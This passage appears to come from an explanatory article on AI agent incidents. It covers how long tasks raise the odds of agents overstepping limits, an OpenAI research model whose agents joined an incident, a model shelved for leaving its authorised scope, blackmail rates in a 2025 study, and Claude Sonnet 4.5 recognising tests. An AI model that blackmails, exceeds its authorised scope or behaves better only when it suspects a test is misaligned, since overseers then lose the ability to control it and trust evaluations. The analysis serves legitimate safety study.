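Working for longer can make an agent more likely to overstep its limits during a task, even if nothing else about the model changes. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in every hour it works. The chance that it does so at least once is about 10 per cent over five hours and 64 per cent over 50 hours. More capable agents can work on their own for longer, and developers give them longer tasks, so we should expect more incidents per task even if the hourly risk stays the same.

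The incident also involved two models that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. About 95 per cent of the agents that took part ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on Sol. If OpenAI had launched equal numbers of both, the research model's agents would have joined in 19 times as often, for reasons that had little to do with size. OpenAI called the research model "highly-persistent", and its training had overlapped with the earlier message boards. However, neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model, so the real ratio could be quite different.

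Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This most recent case is the hardest to judge because, without published rates, we can't say whether the model behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra or whether OpenAI had become stricter after the summer.

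### Better-behaved successors

In the Qwen3 experiments, the larger models trained to follow instructions showed less instrumental behaviour than the smaller ones when the prompt discouraged it, probably because larger models follow instructions better. If so, more capable models would also comply more closely with prompts that encouraged such behaviour.

Anthropic's models changed in a similar way. Claude Opus 4 had one of the highest rates of blackmail in the 2025 study. A few months later, the company reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model in most respects, almost never misbehaved in similar scenarios. But its responses also often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers altered its internal processing to suppress this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often, though still rarely.

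What developers trained the newer model to do apparently mattered more than how capable it was, since it should have done worse if intelligence by itself made systems seek power. Training also seems to have mattered more than capability in OpenAI's research model, but there it pushed the model's behaviour in the wrong direction and nobody noticed in time. Tests are an unreliable way to notice such problems because recognising a test is itself a capability, and a model that is better at it will look better behaved even if its conduct elsewhere hasn't improved.
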